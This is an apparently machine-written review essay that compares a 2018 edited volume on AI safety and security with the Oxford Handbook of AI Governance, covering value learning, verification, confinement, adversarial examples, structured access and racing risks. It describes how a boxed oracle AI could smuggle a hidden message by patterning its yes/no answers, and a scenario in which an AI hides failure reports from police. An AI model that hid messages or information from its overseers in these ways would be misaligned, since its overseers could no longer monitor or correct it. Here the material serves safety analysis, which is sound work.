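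Other contributors extended Omohundro's list. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger added weapons, arguing that whatever its goal, a general AI would face enemies, including rival developers, states and other AIs. James Miller borrowed the economic idea of a beneficial addiction, in which consuming something makes further consumption more rewarding. An AI that enjoyed mathematics, for instance, could use what it learned to modify itself and learn more. He expected a superintelligence to seek such addictions and wanted researchers to find some that promote human welfare. Seth Herd, Jilk and two others considered how an agent's goals might drift as it learns, and found that protecting against drift involves trade-offs with the risk of hacking.

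### Teaching an AI what people value

Giving a system a harmless goal is also difficult, because the goal can lose its meaning as the system learns. Soares imagined an AI built to make diamond, which its designers have defined in terms of carbon atoms. If the AI switches to a nuclear model of physics, it has to work out which protons, neutrons and electrons count as carbon. Tegmark described an AI that must maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven and then concludes that souls do not exist. Soares proposed having the system learn values from labelled examples of good and bad outcomes, although it would have to do so from few examples and recognise when they were ambiguous.

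Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and K. Brent Venable proposed a more formal method, which would measure how far a person's preferences are from a set of ethical principles. It uses CP-nets, a compact way of recording preferences that depend on conditions, such as preferring red if the car is a convertible.

The natural measure is the Kendall tau distance, which for two complete rankings counts the pairs of outcomes that they put in opposite orders. The number of pairs makes this distance hard to compute. With *n* yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ outcomes, so twenty features give about a million outcomes and 550 billion pairs. A companion conference paper, *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018), defines two approximations whose computing time grows only polynomially with the number of features. It also reports experiments on how close they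 come to the true distance.

Handling many people's preferences is harder than handling one person's. Mahendra Prasad asked whose values should count, how to measure them, and how to combine them when people disagree. One of his suggestions was to add some randomness to the voting, so that people would have less reason to misreport what they want. The *Bayesian Investor* reviewer replied that a superintelligence could estimate directly how much each person would gain from each option, and would rarely need a vote.

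Developers have since settled on a cruder source of values. They ask people which of two answers from a language model is better, then train the model on the results. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines this practice using social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, which Prasad had also used. The standard methods assume that everyone has the same preferences. Because people's preferences differ, it isn't clear that these methods satisfy users even on average. Prasad's question about how to combine values is therefore still relevant, although he asked it about a superintelligence.

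### Can anyone prove that an AI is safe?

Jilk objected to words like "guarantee" and "ensure" in writing about AI safety. In his model, an agent repeatedly acts, perceives something, and chooses its next action based on everything so far. Let *H* be the set of all possible histories of actions and perceptions. A set of rules, which Jilk calls a deontology, is a subset *G* of *H* that contains the good histories. He required that *G* include some histories but not all, that the empty history be good, and that an agent in a good history always have some good way to continue. Verifying an agent means showing that it never leaves *G* once it has started there.

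His proof relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. Obedience to *G* is such a property, since some agents obey the rules and others do not. Therefore, no automatic procedure can verify every agent.

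The preprint's proof has a small gap. Jilk's definition of the rules allows the good action to depend on what the agent perceives afterwards, which it cannot know when it acts. The proof needs an action that is good whatever the agent perceives next. A stricter definition closes the gap. Jilk called the result unsurprising and noted that Yudkowsky had already mentioned its essence without proof.

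Despite the theorem, people can still prove that a particular agent is safe. The proof is trivial for an agent that never acts. But developers would need a new proof after every change to the code, and the proof for an agent that learns would have to cover everything it might ever perceive.

As an alternative, Jilk described a "deontological governor", a separate program that checks each proposed action and replaces any that break the rules. Developers could verify the governor once and leave it in place while they changed the rest of the agent. This approach has a problem if the agent can build a successor, because the rules would then have to distinguish safe successor programs from unsafe ones, which is also undecidable. The developers could require every successor to have the same governor, but that would limit what kinds of successor are possible.

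Even a perfect governor would check only actions, but people care about consequences. To predict consequences from actions, designers need models of physics and human behaviour, and neither is complete. Jilk's example is the rule "never kill a human". A list of forbidden methods of killing would have gaps, and a rule against causing a death would require designers to define "cause". This complicates Mark Walker's argument, elsewhere in the volume, that safety researchers should prefer consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, to deontology, which judges them by rules. Walker may be right about ethics, but a consequentialist standard is even harder to check.

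Jilk concluded that researchers should stop talking about certainty, but he accepted that verification could be useful in a narrow, regulated domain. Drug development is such a domain, and *VITAL* relies on tests within a stated context of use instead of general proofs. Testers can review the steps an agent took, run scenarios and simulated attacks, and consult experts when there is no agreed right answer.

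Häggström considered confinement instead. He asked whether a superintelligent AI could still smuggle out a dangerous message if people used it only as an oracle that answers yes or no and loses its memory after each answer. One method would be to answer "yes" at random with a fixed probability whose binary digits spell the message. This would be impractically slow because each extra digit requires about four times as many answers. A message of 100 binary digits, roughly a dozen letters, would take around 10⁶⁰ questions.

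A faster method is to sort questions into types and give every question of one type the same answer, so that each type's answer encodes one digit. Trazzi doubted that this would work unless the humans knew how the AI had sorted the questions and wanted to read the message. The *Bayesian Investor* reviewer thought many other methods could protect people from such messages. The agents that *VITAL* covers retrieve documents and operate other software, so for these uses at least, developers have given AI more ways to act instead of confining it like Häggström's oracle.

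### Attacks on existing systems

Three chapters require no assumptions about superintelligence. One, by Kurakin and colleagues, studies adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Earlier attacks had fed the altered file directly to a trained network. Kurakin's team tested whether the images still cause errors when seen through a camera, as a robot or a car would see them. They printed images designed to fool the image classifier Inception v3, photographed the prints with a mobile phone and gave the photographs to the classifier. It still misclassified a significant fraction of them.

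Trazzi notes that random noise does much less damage, even when it changes the image more. The attack depends on choosing which pixels to change. In this experiment the attackers could inspect the network's parameters, but they expected that others would be able to attack without such access. They also expected others to succeed more often by accounting in advance for the distortions of printing and photography, and hoped somebody would find effective defences.

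Phillip Kuznetsov and six co-authors discussed the first of these possibilities in Part II. They classified attacks by how much the attacker knows about the target, and warned that a patient attacker with little knowledge can build a substitute model and practise on it. Researchers have since tried much more than printed photographs. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023), a survey with almost the same title, cites work on a T-shirt that hides its wearer from person-detection software and an attack on a face recognition system.

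The third chapter covers ordinary security engineering. David Portugal and three colleagues examined the Robot Operating System (ROS), a software framework popular with robotics researchers. ROS had no security by default, and anyone on the network could read the plain-text messages its components exchanged. Portugal's team discussed several remedies, including encryption of the messages and of the connections that carry them, and paid close attention to how much each would slow the robot down. The *Bayesian Investor* reviewer asked why the chapter was in the book, since these measures would not hold back a human-level AI. But the book's title includes security, and an intruder who takes over a robot can use it to do harm even if its designers chose its goals well.

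### One ruler or many rivals?

Maurizio Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* applies a theory of international relations to AI. Offensive realists argue that because there is no world government, a state can't be sure what other states intend and has nobody to protect it, so it tries to gain as much power as it can, ideally enough to dominate the rest. Tinnirello acknowledges the hope that AI will cure terminal diseases, but he is mainly concerned with military AI and political instability, and with how states could manage the risks under these conditions. If the theory is right, the prospect of general AI gives every government a reason to hurry, even if they would all be safer going slowly.

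Trazzi objected that the argument would apply to any highly destructive weapon. That makes the argument less original, but no less likely to be true of AI. Scholars of international politics have since written much more about the subject, and Furendal and Lundgren's 2026 handbook is entirely about it.

Torres drew the more drastic conclusion that, since there is no world government, a friendly superintelligence should govern the world. He expected technologies such as engineered pathogens to let a single person cause human extinction, and presented evidence that some people would want to. If a thousand people had such a weapon and each had a one in a thousand chance of using it, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The *Bayesian Investor* reviewer pointed out that such calculations treat each person's risk as independent, which in his view drastically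 overstates the total. He also doubted that a single world ruler would be as wise and stable as Torres imagined.

By contrast, Brin wanted many independent AIs of roughly equal power, with incentives to hold each other accountable, as rivals do in markets, courts and science. He admitted that this would be difficult to set up. Gus Bekdash proposed 22 principles modelled on the checks that have kept people safe from each other, including that AIs should be diverse and that designers should program every AI to die. He relied on global law to enforce these principles, but Tinnirello's theory gives little reason to expect states to agree on such law.

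Bostrom's chapter on openness falls between these positions. He argued that publishing AI research speeds up progress in the short term and lets outsiders work on safety. As general AI gets closer, however, openness could lead to a tight race in which developers neglect safety, so he saw advantages in a single leader. Chessen, whose concern was more immediate, forecast that within ten years people would be unable to tell whether they were dealing with a human online. He recommended US policies against automated propaganda, including privacy laws.

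### How technical is the book?

The table sorts all 28 chapters by kind and origin.

| Kind | Reprints | New chapters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion essay | Joy; Kurzweil; Brin | Frenkel; Warwick | 5 |
| Philosophical or conceptual argument | Omohundro; Bostrom and Yudkowsky; Tegmark | Herd and colleagues; Miller; Prasad; Sotala; Turchin and Denkenberger; Umbrello and De Bellis; Walker | 10 |
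| Formal or algorithmic work | Drexler; Soares | Häggström; Jilk; Loreggia and colleagues | 5 |
| Security engineering | Kurakin and colleagues | Kuznetsov and colleagues; Portugal and colleagues | 3 |
| Policy and politics | Chessen; Bostrom | Bekdash; Tinnirello; Torres | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 17 | 28 |

A few of these placements are debatable. For instance, Soares wrote mostly in prose, and Prasad drew on a mathematical field. By this count, formal work and security engineering make up eight of the 28 chapters, a small share for a book its publisher presented as technical.

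The largest group is also the most mixed. Kaj Sotala criticised a model that estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe as the probability that every event in a series occurs. He argued that catastrophe could happen in many separate ways, and that an AI could kill more than ten million people without overpowering all of humanity. Steven Umbrello and Angelo De Bellis recommended value-sensitive design, in which designers consult affected people from an early stage and keep revising their work as new values emerge.

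The two new opinion essays are further from AI research. Kevin Warwick disputed Roger Penrose's 1994 claims about brains and machine understanding. The mathematician Edward Frenkel described how dissociation after a trauma had affected his life in research. He argued that because humans will program the AI, somebody should look after the mental health of the people who work on its safety.

The volume includes some of the technical safety research of its time, notably on adversarial examples and value learning, but other important work from 2016 and 2017 has no chapter of its own. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues published a list of concrete problems in AI safety, such as how to stop a system from exploiting flaws in its reward. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained systems using human comparisons between pairs of short clips of the systems' behaviour, an early version of the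 method developers now use for language models. The volume also has no chapter devoted to interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a trained network.

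## What does the Oxford Handbook of AI Governance contain?

The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance has 49 chapters in nine sections and almost 1,100 pages. Four of its seven editors, Justin Bullock, Yu-Che Chen, Johannes Himmelreich and Matthew Young, work in schools of public policy or public administration. The other three are Valerie Hudson, a scholar of international affairs, Anton Korinek, an economist, and Baobao Zhang, who studies the politics of AI. None of the seven holds a post in computer science. Korinek and Zhang also have positions at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that began at Oxford.

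The editors divided the sections among themselves:

| Section | Section editors | Chapters | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction and overview | Bullock | 5 | Theory, benefits and harms, alignment, history, consulting stakeholders |
| 2. Value foundations | Himmelreich | 7 | Fairness, privacy, accountability, explainability, power, injustice, community |
| 3. Regulatory ecosystem | Hudson | 6 | Transnational rules, permits for AI, AI that is loyal to its user, information markets |
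| 4. Frameworks and approaches | Chen and Young | 4 | Public organisations, public values, system safety |
| 5. Assessment and implementation | Young and Chen | 5 | Automated administration, transparency, audits, bias ratings, policymaking |
| 6. Governance from the ground up | Zhang | 5 | Public opinion, technology workers, access to models, complexity |
| 7. Economic dimensions | Korinek | 5 | Unemployment, democracy, shared prosperity, the future of work |
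| 8. Domestic policy applications | Himmelreich | 5 | Benefit claims, surveillance, cities, health care, finance |
| 9. International politics | Bullock | 7 | US–China relations, military AI, the EU, the Global South, NATO |

Some chapters are in unexpected sections. Section 6, for example, is meant to present the views of the public, affected communities and activists, but it includes a chapter on how developers should release their models. Every editor wrote or co-wrote a chapter. Editors wrote or co-wrote seven chapters in total, and six of these are in a section that one of their authors edited. Another publisher, Exon Publications, would require two independent reviewers for such chapters.

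In their introduction, Bullock, Chen and colleagues (2023) define AI and governance. They argue that societies already govern themselves by combining people with machines and other artificial entities, such as markets and organisations, and that modern AI is being added to this combination.

### The authors

Eighty people wrote the 49 chapters. None of the 46 authors in Yampolskiy's 2018 volume is among them.

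*The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, Table of Contents* lists each contributor's affiliation at the time of writing. Four of the five chapters in the opening section have an author from GovAI, the Future of Humanity Institute or one of two similar centres at Cambridge. Elsewhere in the book, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic wrote about information markets, Katya Klinova of the Partnership on AI wrote about shared prosperity, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute co-wrote the chapter on loyal AI.

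Researchers from the specialist institutes defined the field at the front of the book, and scholars from established university disciplines wrote most of the rest. These scholars include the economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT, the political scientists Carles Boix of Princeton and Sarah Kreps of Cornell, and the law professors Cary Coglianese of Pennsylvania and Daniel Ho of Stanford. At least eight authors were still doctoral students. The chapter on the US Social Security Administration has one author who worked there and another who had retired from it.

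### Dafoe's definition and three lenses

Allan Dafoe, who was president of GovAI and worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote the opening chapter, *AI Governance*. He uses the term in two senses. In the descriptive sense, AI governance is the norms, laws and institutions that shape AI. In the normative sense, it is the aspiration that these promote good decisions, meaning effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive ones. Dafoe emphasises AI much more advanced than the systems of 2022, and cites a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median forecast was that broadly human-level AI would more likely than not exist by 2060.

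He groups the extreme risks into four clusters. The first is that AI could weaken the position of workers and strengthen authoritarian governments. The others are that it could make wars between great powers more likely, that it could escape human control, and that competition could force people to give up things they value. He reminds those sceptical about loss of control that societies have never fully solved how to control armies, corporations and political parties. As these bodies adopt AI, he expects the problem of controlling them to become entangled with the problem of controlling AI.

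Dafoe then offers three "lenses", each of which compares AI with a class of older inventions:

- **General purpose technology.** Like steam engines or electricity, AI is an input to many activities and makes further inventions possible. Such technologies enrich societies as a whole but harm particular groups, who may resist them. They also matter to national power, so states compete over them, and arms control is hard because the same technology has civilian and military uses.
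- **Information technology.** A model costs a great deal to train and comparatively little to run for one more user, which favours a few large firms and widens income gaps. Consumption may become more equal, though. A billionaire mostly uses the same films, navigation apps and social media as someone on a median wage.
- **Intelligence technology.** This class covers anything that improves the ability to solve cognitive tasks, from an abacus to a bureaucracy, a market or a military general staff. The more autonomous ones may not do what their masters want. With AI, the adviser may be so much more intelligent than the person it serves that the person doesn't know what to ask.

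Dafoe asks readers to treat his claims as hypotheses. He thinks the intelligence lens reveals the most important effects of AI, but admits it is the least developed in the literature. It also has the weakest historical analogies, because bureaucracies and general staffs consist of people, whom a government can dismiss or prosecute and who share most of its citizens' needs. The comparison still supports his practical conclusion that social scientists, who have long studied disobedient agents, should work with AI researchers on alignment.

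### How far would rivals race?

The second half of Dafoe's chapter is about institutions. For any new problem, he suggests asking who bears the side effects of a technology and whether an existing body has the authority and competence to manage them. Traffic safety agencies are a reasonable fit for self-driving cars, but no comparable body exists for military rivalry between great powers. Like Tinnirello in the 2018 volume, Dafoe starts from the absence of a world government, but he says much more about possible solutions.

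He uses a model called the war of attrition, in which each side keeps raising the risk until one gives up, to estimate how much danger rational rivals would accept. Economists treat this as an auction in which the loser also pays. The arithmetic is easiest if each side makes only one bid. Suppose the prize is worth *v* to a side, where *v* is a random number between 0 and 1 that only that side knows. If the side bids as though its value were *x*, it wins with probability *x* and expects to gain *vx* − *b*(*x*), where *b*(*x*) is the bid. Bidding according to its true value is best only if the slope of *b* at *v* equals *v*, which gives *b*(*v*) = *v*²/2. The average bid is then 1/6, a third of the average value of 1/2.

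Dafoe infers that a leader who values winning as much as avoiding nuclear war should be willing to race "up to a 33% chance of nuclear war". "Up to" understates the risk, because a third is the average. In this auction, a side with the highest possible value bids half that value.

He expects a real race to be worse than the one in the model. Leaders may be overconfident, or may care about honour and staying in power. They may also not know what risks the other side is taking. If experts disagree about what makes an AI safe, each side may honestly believe that its programme is the careful one.

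Dafoe's remedies include unilateral restraint, treaties and neutral bodies that verify compliance. Inspections have to reveal enough to reassure a rival without exposing secrets that would help it attack. He thinks AI will be harder to control than nuclear weapons, partly because it has far more civilian value and partly because further progress keeps bringing benefits, whereas a state's 300th warhead adds little to its security.

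The cluster of risks Dafoe calls "value erosion" can arise without an accident, because competition pushes people to sacrifice things they value whenever those things get in the way of winning. A common objection is that competition and technology have so far made human life better. Dafoe replies that this may be because industrial economies needed educated, free workers, and that AI could end that need. His reply is plausible, but it depends on AI replacing much more labour than it makes valuable, and he leaves open whether it will.

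### Benefits, harms and disagreement

*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) covers some of the same risks with more examples and less theory. It also discusses the benefits at greater length. AI could improve health and education, help societies deal with climate change and epidemics, and perhaps encourage moral progress, for example by questioning people about their reasoning as Socrates did.

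Jess Whittlestone and Sam Clarke, both then at Cambridge, describe five kinds of harm and trace each from existing cases to a possible extreme. They discuss conflict first, beginning with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. They also worry that automated military decisions could escalate a war too quickly for anyone to intervene. They compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped a trillion dollars off the stock market in about 36 minutes. A war could be worse, because no authority could force the combatants to stop. AI could also make society more vulnerable to attacks and accidents. It could concentrate power, since firms with the most data and computing power build the best products and so gain more of both. And it could damage public debate, although they note that researchers disagree about whether recommendation algorithms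 polarise people.

The last harm is losing control of the future to AI systems. Whittlestone and Clarke's argument assumes that AI will become capable enough for people to want to automate most of the economy, and that people won't understand it well enough to be sure it does what its operators intend. They consider the second assumption better supported, because developers train systems by trial and error, without necessarily knowing how the result works. They imagine police forces using AI to make communities safer, and discovering later that it has reduced complaints by hiding information about failures. If society depended on the system by then, correcting it might be impossible. They consider a gradual loss of control more plausible than a sudden takeover by one system.

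Many of these risks come with benefits, and people will disagree about which risks to accept. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare will choose differently from someone who cares most about equality. Whittlestone and Clarke therefore look for legitimate decision procedures, which the public can examine, revise and appeal against. They concede that people also disagree about procedures, though probably less. They say little about who could make technology companies adopt such a procedure. Their more concrete proposals include testing systems before they are sold, and tracking benchmark scores and computing power for early warning of new capabilities.

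### Using a model without possessing it

One way to limit misuse is to control who can use a model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes that developers let people use an AI system without giving them the information they would need to rebuild or alter it.

His main example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Approved users sent it text over the internet and received a reply, but the model stayed on the company's servers. DNA synthesis laboratories work in a similar way when they screen orders for dangerous sequences.

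Structured access needs two kinds of control. The first kind, use controls, limits what people do with the system. Developers can build these controls into the software or into the rules for getting access. To prevent medical diagnosis, for instance, a developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want a diagnosis. The second kind, modification and reproduction controls, stops users from getting around these limits by retraining the model or building a copy from its outputs.

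Before Shevlane, discussion of this subject was mostly about which research to publish. He argues that selective publication cannot work well because a model is both information and a tool. Someone can reveal some facts in a medical record and withhold others, but no portion of the instructions for making something allows only the good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers who were worried about a chatbot's offensive replies published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully. Published information also cannot be recalled.

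Structured access can work on a user's own machine, which is necessary for a car that may lose its internet connection. One technique adds parameters that have no effect unless someone alters them, in which case the model's performance collapses. But the developer cannot see what happens on someone else's computer. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can monitor use, ban customers, limit the number of queries and withdraw a feature that proves harmful.

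It can also let outside companies build narrow products. Shevlane describes a mathematics chatbot that places each user's question after a few sample questions and answers, including a polite refusal to answer a question about a US election. The model is meant to copy this pattern and refuse everything except mathematics. This is a weak barrier by itself, and users of later chatbots became good at getting around the chatbots' instructions. Shevlane's stronger protection is that the developer can see the prompts and cut off the product.

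Shevlane answers the objection that this gives AI companies too much power by saying that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power evenly. Publication lets each person use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. Modern handcuffs, for example, are widely available but mainly help the police, who have the legal right to use them. Similarly, employees cannot install workplace surveillance software to monitor their boss.

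The handcuffs argument works well for surveillance software but less well for a general-purpose model, which a small firm or university laboratory can use without any special authority. One company's controls also can't stop another from publishing a similar model, as Meta and DeepSeek later did with their own powerful language models. Shevlane's proposal therefore depends on regulation, which he mentions as an addition to it.

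### Lessons from accidents

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, thinks researchers are mistaken to concentrate on the model. His example is the 2016 list of concrete safety problems by Amodei and colleagues, which Dafoe praises for directing safety research toward existing systems. Dobbe takes seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, who studied accidents in aircraft and other software-controlled machines.

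Her basic lesson is that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine, so a system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe. In predictive policing, a developer may remove measurable bias from a model's output, but officers who already over-police certain districts will still make more arrests there. Those arrests then become training data for the next model.

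Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if outside conditions are bad enough. This definition directs designers to states they can rule out in advance, instead of to the odds of a particular failure. To find such states, Dobbe describes any automated system as a controller that has to meet four conditions:

- It has goals, including limits it must not cross.
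- It can affect the process it controls.
- It can observe the state of that process.
- It has an adequate model of how the process works.

Dobbe applies this to a childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands, where officials relying partly on an algorithmic risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and did not account for how a false accusation affects a family. Many of the families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that if the designers had included those effects in the model of the process, they could have written rules to prevent them.

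Another lesson, on blame, is Leveson's advice to change the conditions in which people make mistakes, for instance by making errors visible while there is still time to reverse them. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Most journalists concentrated on the driver. US accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision and having no good way to deal with drivers who trust automation too much.

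Accidents also come from software that does exactly what its programmers were told to make it do. Leveson traced nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements and not to coding errors. And safe systems become riskier over time as managers cut costs, so Dobbe recommends audits, investigations and a way for staff to report problems without punishment. (Deborah Raji, with whom he had earlier written about AI accidents, has a chapter on audits in the next section of the handbook.)

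Dobbe and Dafoe both cite Uber and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Dafoe uses them as evidence that commercial races lead firms to take excessive risks, while Dobbe uses them as evidence of a bad safety culture. The two explanations are compatible, since competition was one reason Boeing skipped checks.

Dobbe's method suits a system with a known purpose. It is much harder to apply to a language model that millions of people use for different purposes, because nobody can list all the processes it will affect. He calls such models "unsafe by design" for roughly this reason, and suggests that the main value of his approach may be to show when not to use AI. He later applied system safety to the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025).

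### Advanced AI or present uses?

The chapters by Dafoe, Whittlestone and Clarke make the handbook look more concerned with advanced AI than it is. One way to check this is to sort all 49 chapters by main subject, using their titles and, for the chapters discussed above, their texts. The first group is for chapters mainly about AI far beyond the systems of 2022, or about harm to whole societies or the balance between states. The second is for chapters mainly about AI in a particular setting, such as public administration, law, work, health or finance.

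By this rule, eight chapters deal mainly with advanced AI and large-scale risks. Besides the two by Dafoe and by Whittlestone and Clarke, they are:

- Korinek and Avital Balwit on alignment;
- Ben Garfinkel on the history of technology;
- Acemoglu on the harms of AI;
- Boix on democracy;
- Korinek and Megan Juelfs on a future that may have no work;
- Michael Horowitz and two co-authors on the balance of power.

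Ten chapters are about particular settings. Three cover public organisations, automated administration and policymaking, two cover unemployment and shared prosperity, and the other five make up Section 8.

The remaining 31 chapters make up nearly two-thirds of the total. Six are about international politics, and 25 discuss principles, regulations or methods that could apply to almost any AI.

The classification of several chapters is doubtful. Korinek and Balwit's chapter on alignment may apply equally to existing systems, and the chapters by Garfinkel, Acemoglu and Boix may be mainly about past or present technology. Excluding these four would reduce the first group from eight chapters to four. Keeping them and adding Shevlane's chapter and four chapters on military AI and great-power politics would increase it to 13.

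The size of the second group is just as uncertain. The two economic chapters may be forecasts, and removing them would reduce the group from ten chapters to eight. But Dobbe's chapter, whose cases all come from existing systems, might also belong there, as might the chapters on public values and on technology workers and Seth Lazar's chapter on power. According to the abstract in MINT Research's *Chapter on AI and Power in Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Lazar discusses how states, local governments and employers already use AI to exercise power over people. Adding these four chapters to the original ten would make 14. Even with all the additions to both groups, 20 general chapters would remain, more than in either group.

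### From preprint to print

The first chapters appeared long before the book. Dobbe and Shevlane released preprints of their chapters early in 2022, and Whittlestone and Clarke's preprint followed in June. Princeton's library had found the online edition of Bullock and colleagues' handbook by 10 February 2022, and catalogued it as a database with monthly updates. The plan for the book seems to have changed, since the table in Shevlane's preprint is numbered as part of chapter 39, but the chapter is number 31 in the finished book.

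Sources give different publication dates for Bullock and colleagues' handbook. One German library dates the online version to 2023 and the print copyright to 2024. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper, dates Korinek and Juelfs's chapter to April 2023 and gives its page numbers. A German bookseller lists the e-book for April 2024 and the hardback for 17 October 2024, more than two and a half years after the first preprints. An Indian edition followed in October 2025.

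Law and technology have changed since the chapters were written. Whittlestone and Clarke discussed the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI regulation, including its bans on social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, with added rules for general-purpose models, and it entered into force that August, about eleven weeks before the hardback's release. The bans have applied since February 2025, and Whittlestone and Clarke's warning that "manipulative" would be hard to define is still relevant. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment to the Act delays the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also bans AI-generated intimate imagery from December 2026.

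Shevlane's main example became outdated even sooner. He reported that OpenAI was keen to stop other companies from building open-ended chatbots with GPT-3, but would probably accept one that answered only mathematics questions. In November 2022 OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. By September 2026, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, the company was making its newest flagship model available to paying ChatGPT users, although the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI had dropped the rule against general chatbots but still used the method Shevlane described, running the model on servers the developer controls.

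Dafoe's chapter has a smaller problem of the same kind. He wrote that a US bill to support chip manufacturing was "likely to provide" about $50 billion. Congress passed the bill in the summer of 2022, but a copy for an autumn 2025 course still has the old wording.

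## How uneven are the chapters, and why?

People often complain that edited volumes are uneven, but they use the word for several different faults. One chapter may have a weaker argument or poorer evidence than the rest, or require far more technical knowledge. Two chapters may repeat or contradict each other without their authors noticing. Or the book may leave out a topic that its title implies it covers. A book can have any one of these faults without the others, so it makes sense to check for them separately.

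The publisher says the 2018 volume ranges from opinion essays to formal algorithms. These differ in technical level, and perhaps in genre, but not necessarily in quality, since a carefully reasoned opinion essay can be better than a formal paper that proves something trivial.

### Argument and evidence

Judging an argument takes close reading, and few reviewers have the space to report on every chapter. Vahid Nick Pay's *AI governance: a review of the Oxford handbook of AI governance* (2025) reviews a 49-chapter book in three pages. Kevin Macnish reviewed the same book for *Computer Law & Security Review*. The publisher of Bullock and colleagues quotes him as calling it "a fair starting point" and many of its chapters clear and well written. "Many" suggests that he didn't think so of all of them, but publishers choose excerpts to sell books, so they are unlikely to quote a reviewer naming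 a weak chapter.

Full reviews of similar handbooks are more informative, although they are also kind. Wong (2024), in *Book Review*, commented on all 29 chapters of *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence* in five pages and criticised two. In one, Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett are optimistic that "self-driving contracts", in which software keeps adjusting what each party owes, will eventually replace ordinary ones. Wong thought the technology might be much further off than they assume. He added that people might refuse these contracts even if they worked, because they prefer terms written in words and fixed obligations.

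The other chapter is by John Zerilli, who argues that British courts or legislators should create a new legal claim for victims of deepfakes, which are images or videos altered with AI to include another person's face or voice. Wong wanted more on data protection law, which probably already applies, because making a deepfake of an identifiable person involves processing that person's data. He called this a minor comment, but it seems more serious, since Zerilli's case for a new claim depends on how much existing law leaves uncovered.

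Franklin (2023), in *Book Review*, discussed 16 of the 28 chapters in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* and criticised none. He sorted them by six meanings of "responsibility", such as having a good character, causing an outcome, and having to put things right afterwards. He acknowledged that the book doesn't use this scheme, so his review may make the chapters look more connected than they are. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, wrote an even more favourable review of *The Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law* and found no fault with any of its 26 chapters (Bell, 2025, in *Book Review*).

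Reviewers criticised two of the 83 chapters in these three books, but that is weak evidence that the other 81 are sound. Franklin did not discuss twelve chapters, and Bell wrote mainly about what lawyers could learn from the book. Academic reviewers are also probably gentler on people they may meet at conferences.

The 2018 volume had tougher reviewers. The *Bayesian Investor* reviewer and Trazzi, neither of whom contributed a chapter, disputed the arguments of Omohundro, Prasad, Häggström, Tinnirello and Torres. Both published online without journal editing, but they engaged with the chapters' reasoning more than most of the academic reviewers did. The third outside review, in *International Affairs*, is less reassuring because the sentence the publisher quotes from it gets the book's structure wrong.

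Even a good chapter can contain errors that a reviewer would be unlikely to catch. Jilk's preprint has a gap, and Dafoe writes "up to a 33% chance" for a figure that is really an average. Neither error destroys the argument, but a referee who worked through the mathematics could have found them.

### Technical level

Differences in technical level are much easier to see. In the 2018 volume, Frenkel's essay about trauma comes immediately before Häggström's calculations about a confined AI, and few readers will find both equally easy to follow.

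Unfamiliar theory can be a barrier as well as mathematics. In his *Book review* (2024) of Simon Lindgren's *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence*, Rudolph warns that some of the handbook's 76 chapters are hard going for anyone without a background in critical theory, sociology or philosophy. He mostly defends this difficulty, because he thinks the contributors usually have complex ideas to convey, though they sometimes make matters more complicated than necessary. One contributor, for example, analyses digital capitalism with the Marxist concept of reification, which a computer scientist might find impenetrable.

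Editors can reduce the problem by starting with chapters that explain the vocabulary. In the private-law handbook, John McDermid and two co-authors introduce machine learning before the lawyers discuss it. Bell praised the generative-AI handbook for doing something similar. Its first part explains terms readers need for the other three parts, from "large language model" to "hypernudge". An ordinary nudge might be a shop putting salad in front of the sweets, whereas a hypernudge is an AI system rearranging an entire online shop to suit each visitor's biases. The 2018 volume has no introductory chapter of this kind.

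### Overlap and contradiction

Similar wording in chapter titles can suggest overlap where there may be little. In the Oxford handbook by Bullock and colleagues, two chapters in Section 6, by Jasmine McNealy and Laurin Weissinger, have "complexity" in their titles. Hudson writes about a "regulatory ecosystem" for AI, and Bernd Wirtz and two co-authors about an "ecosystem framework". "Ecosystem" is a fashionable word in management and policy, so authors who use it may have little else in common.

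Reviewers' summaries give better evidence. At least three chapters in the private-law handbook deal with the legal status of AI systems:

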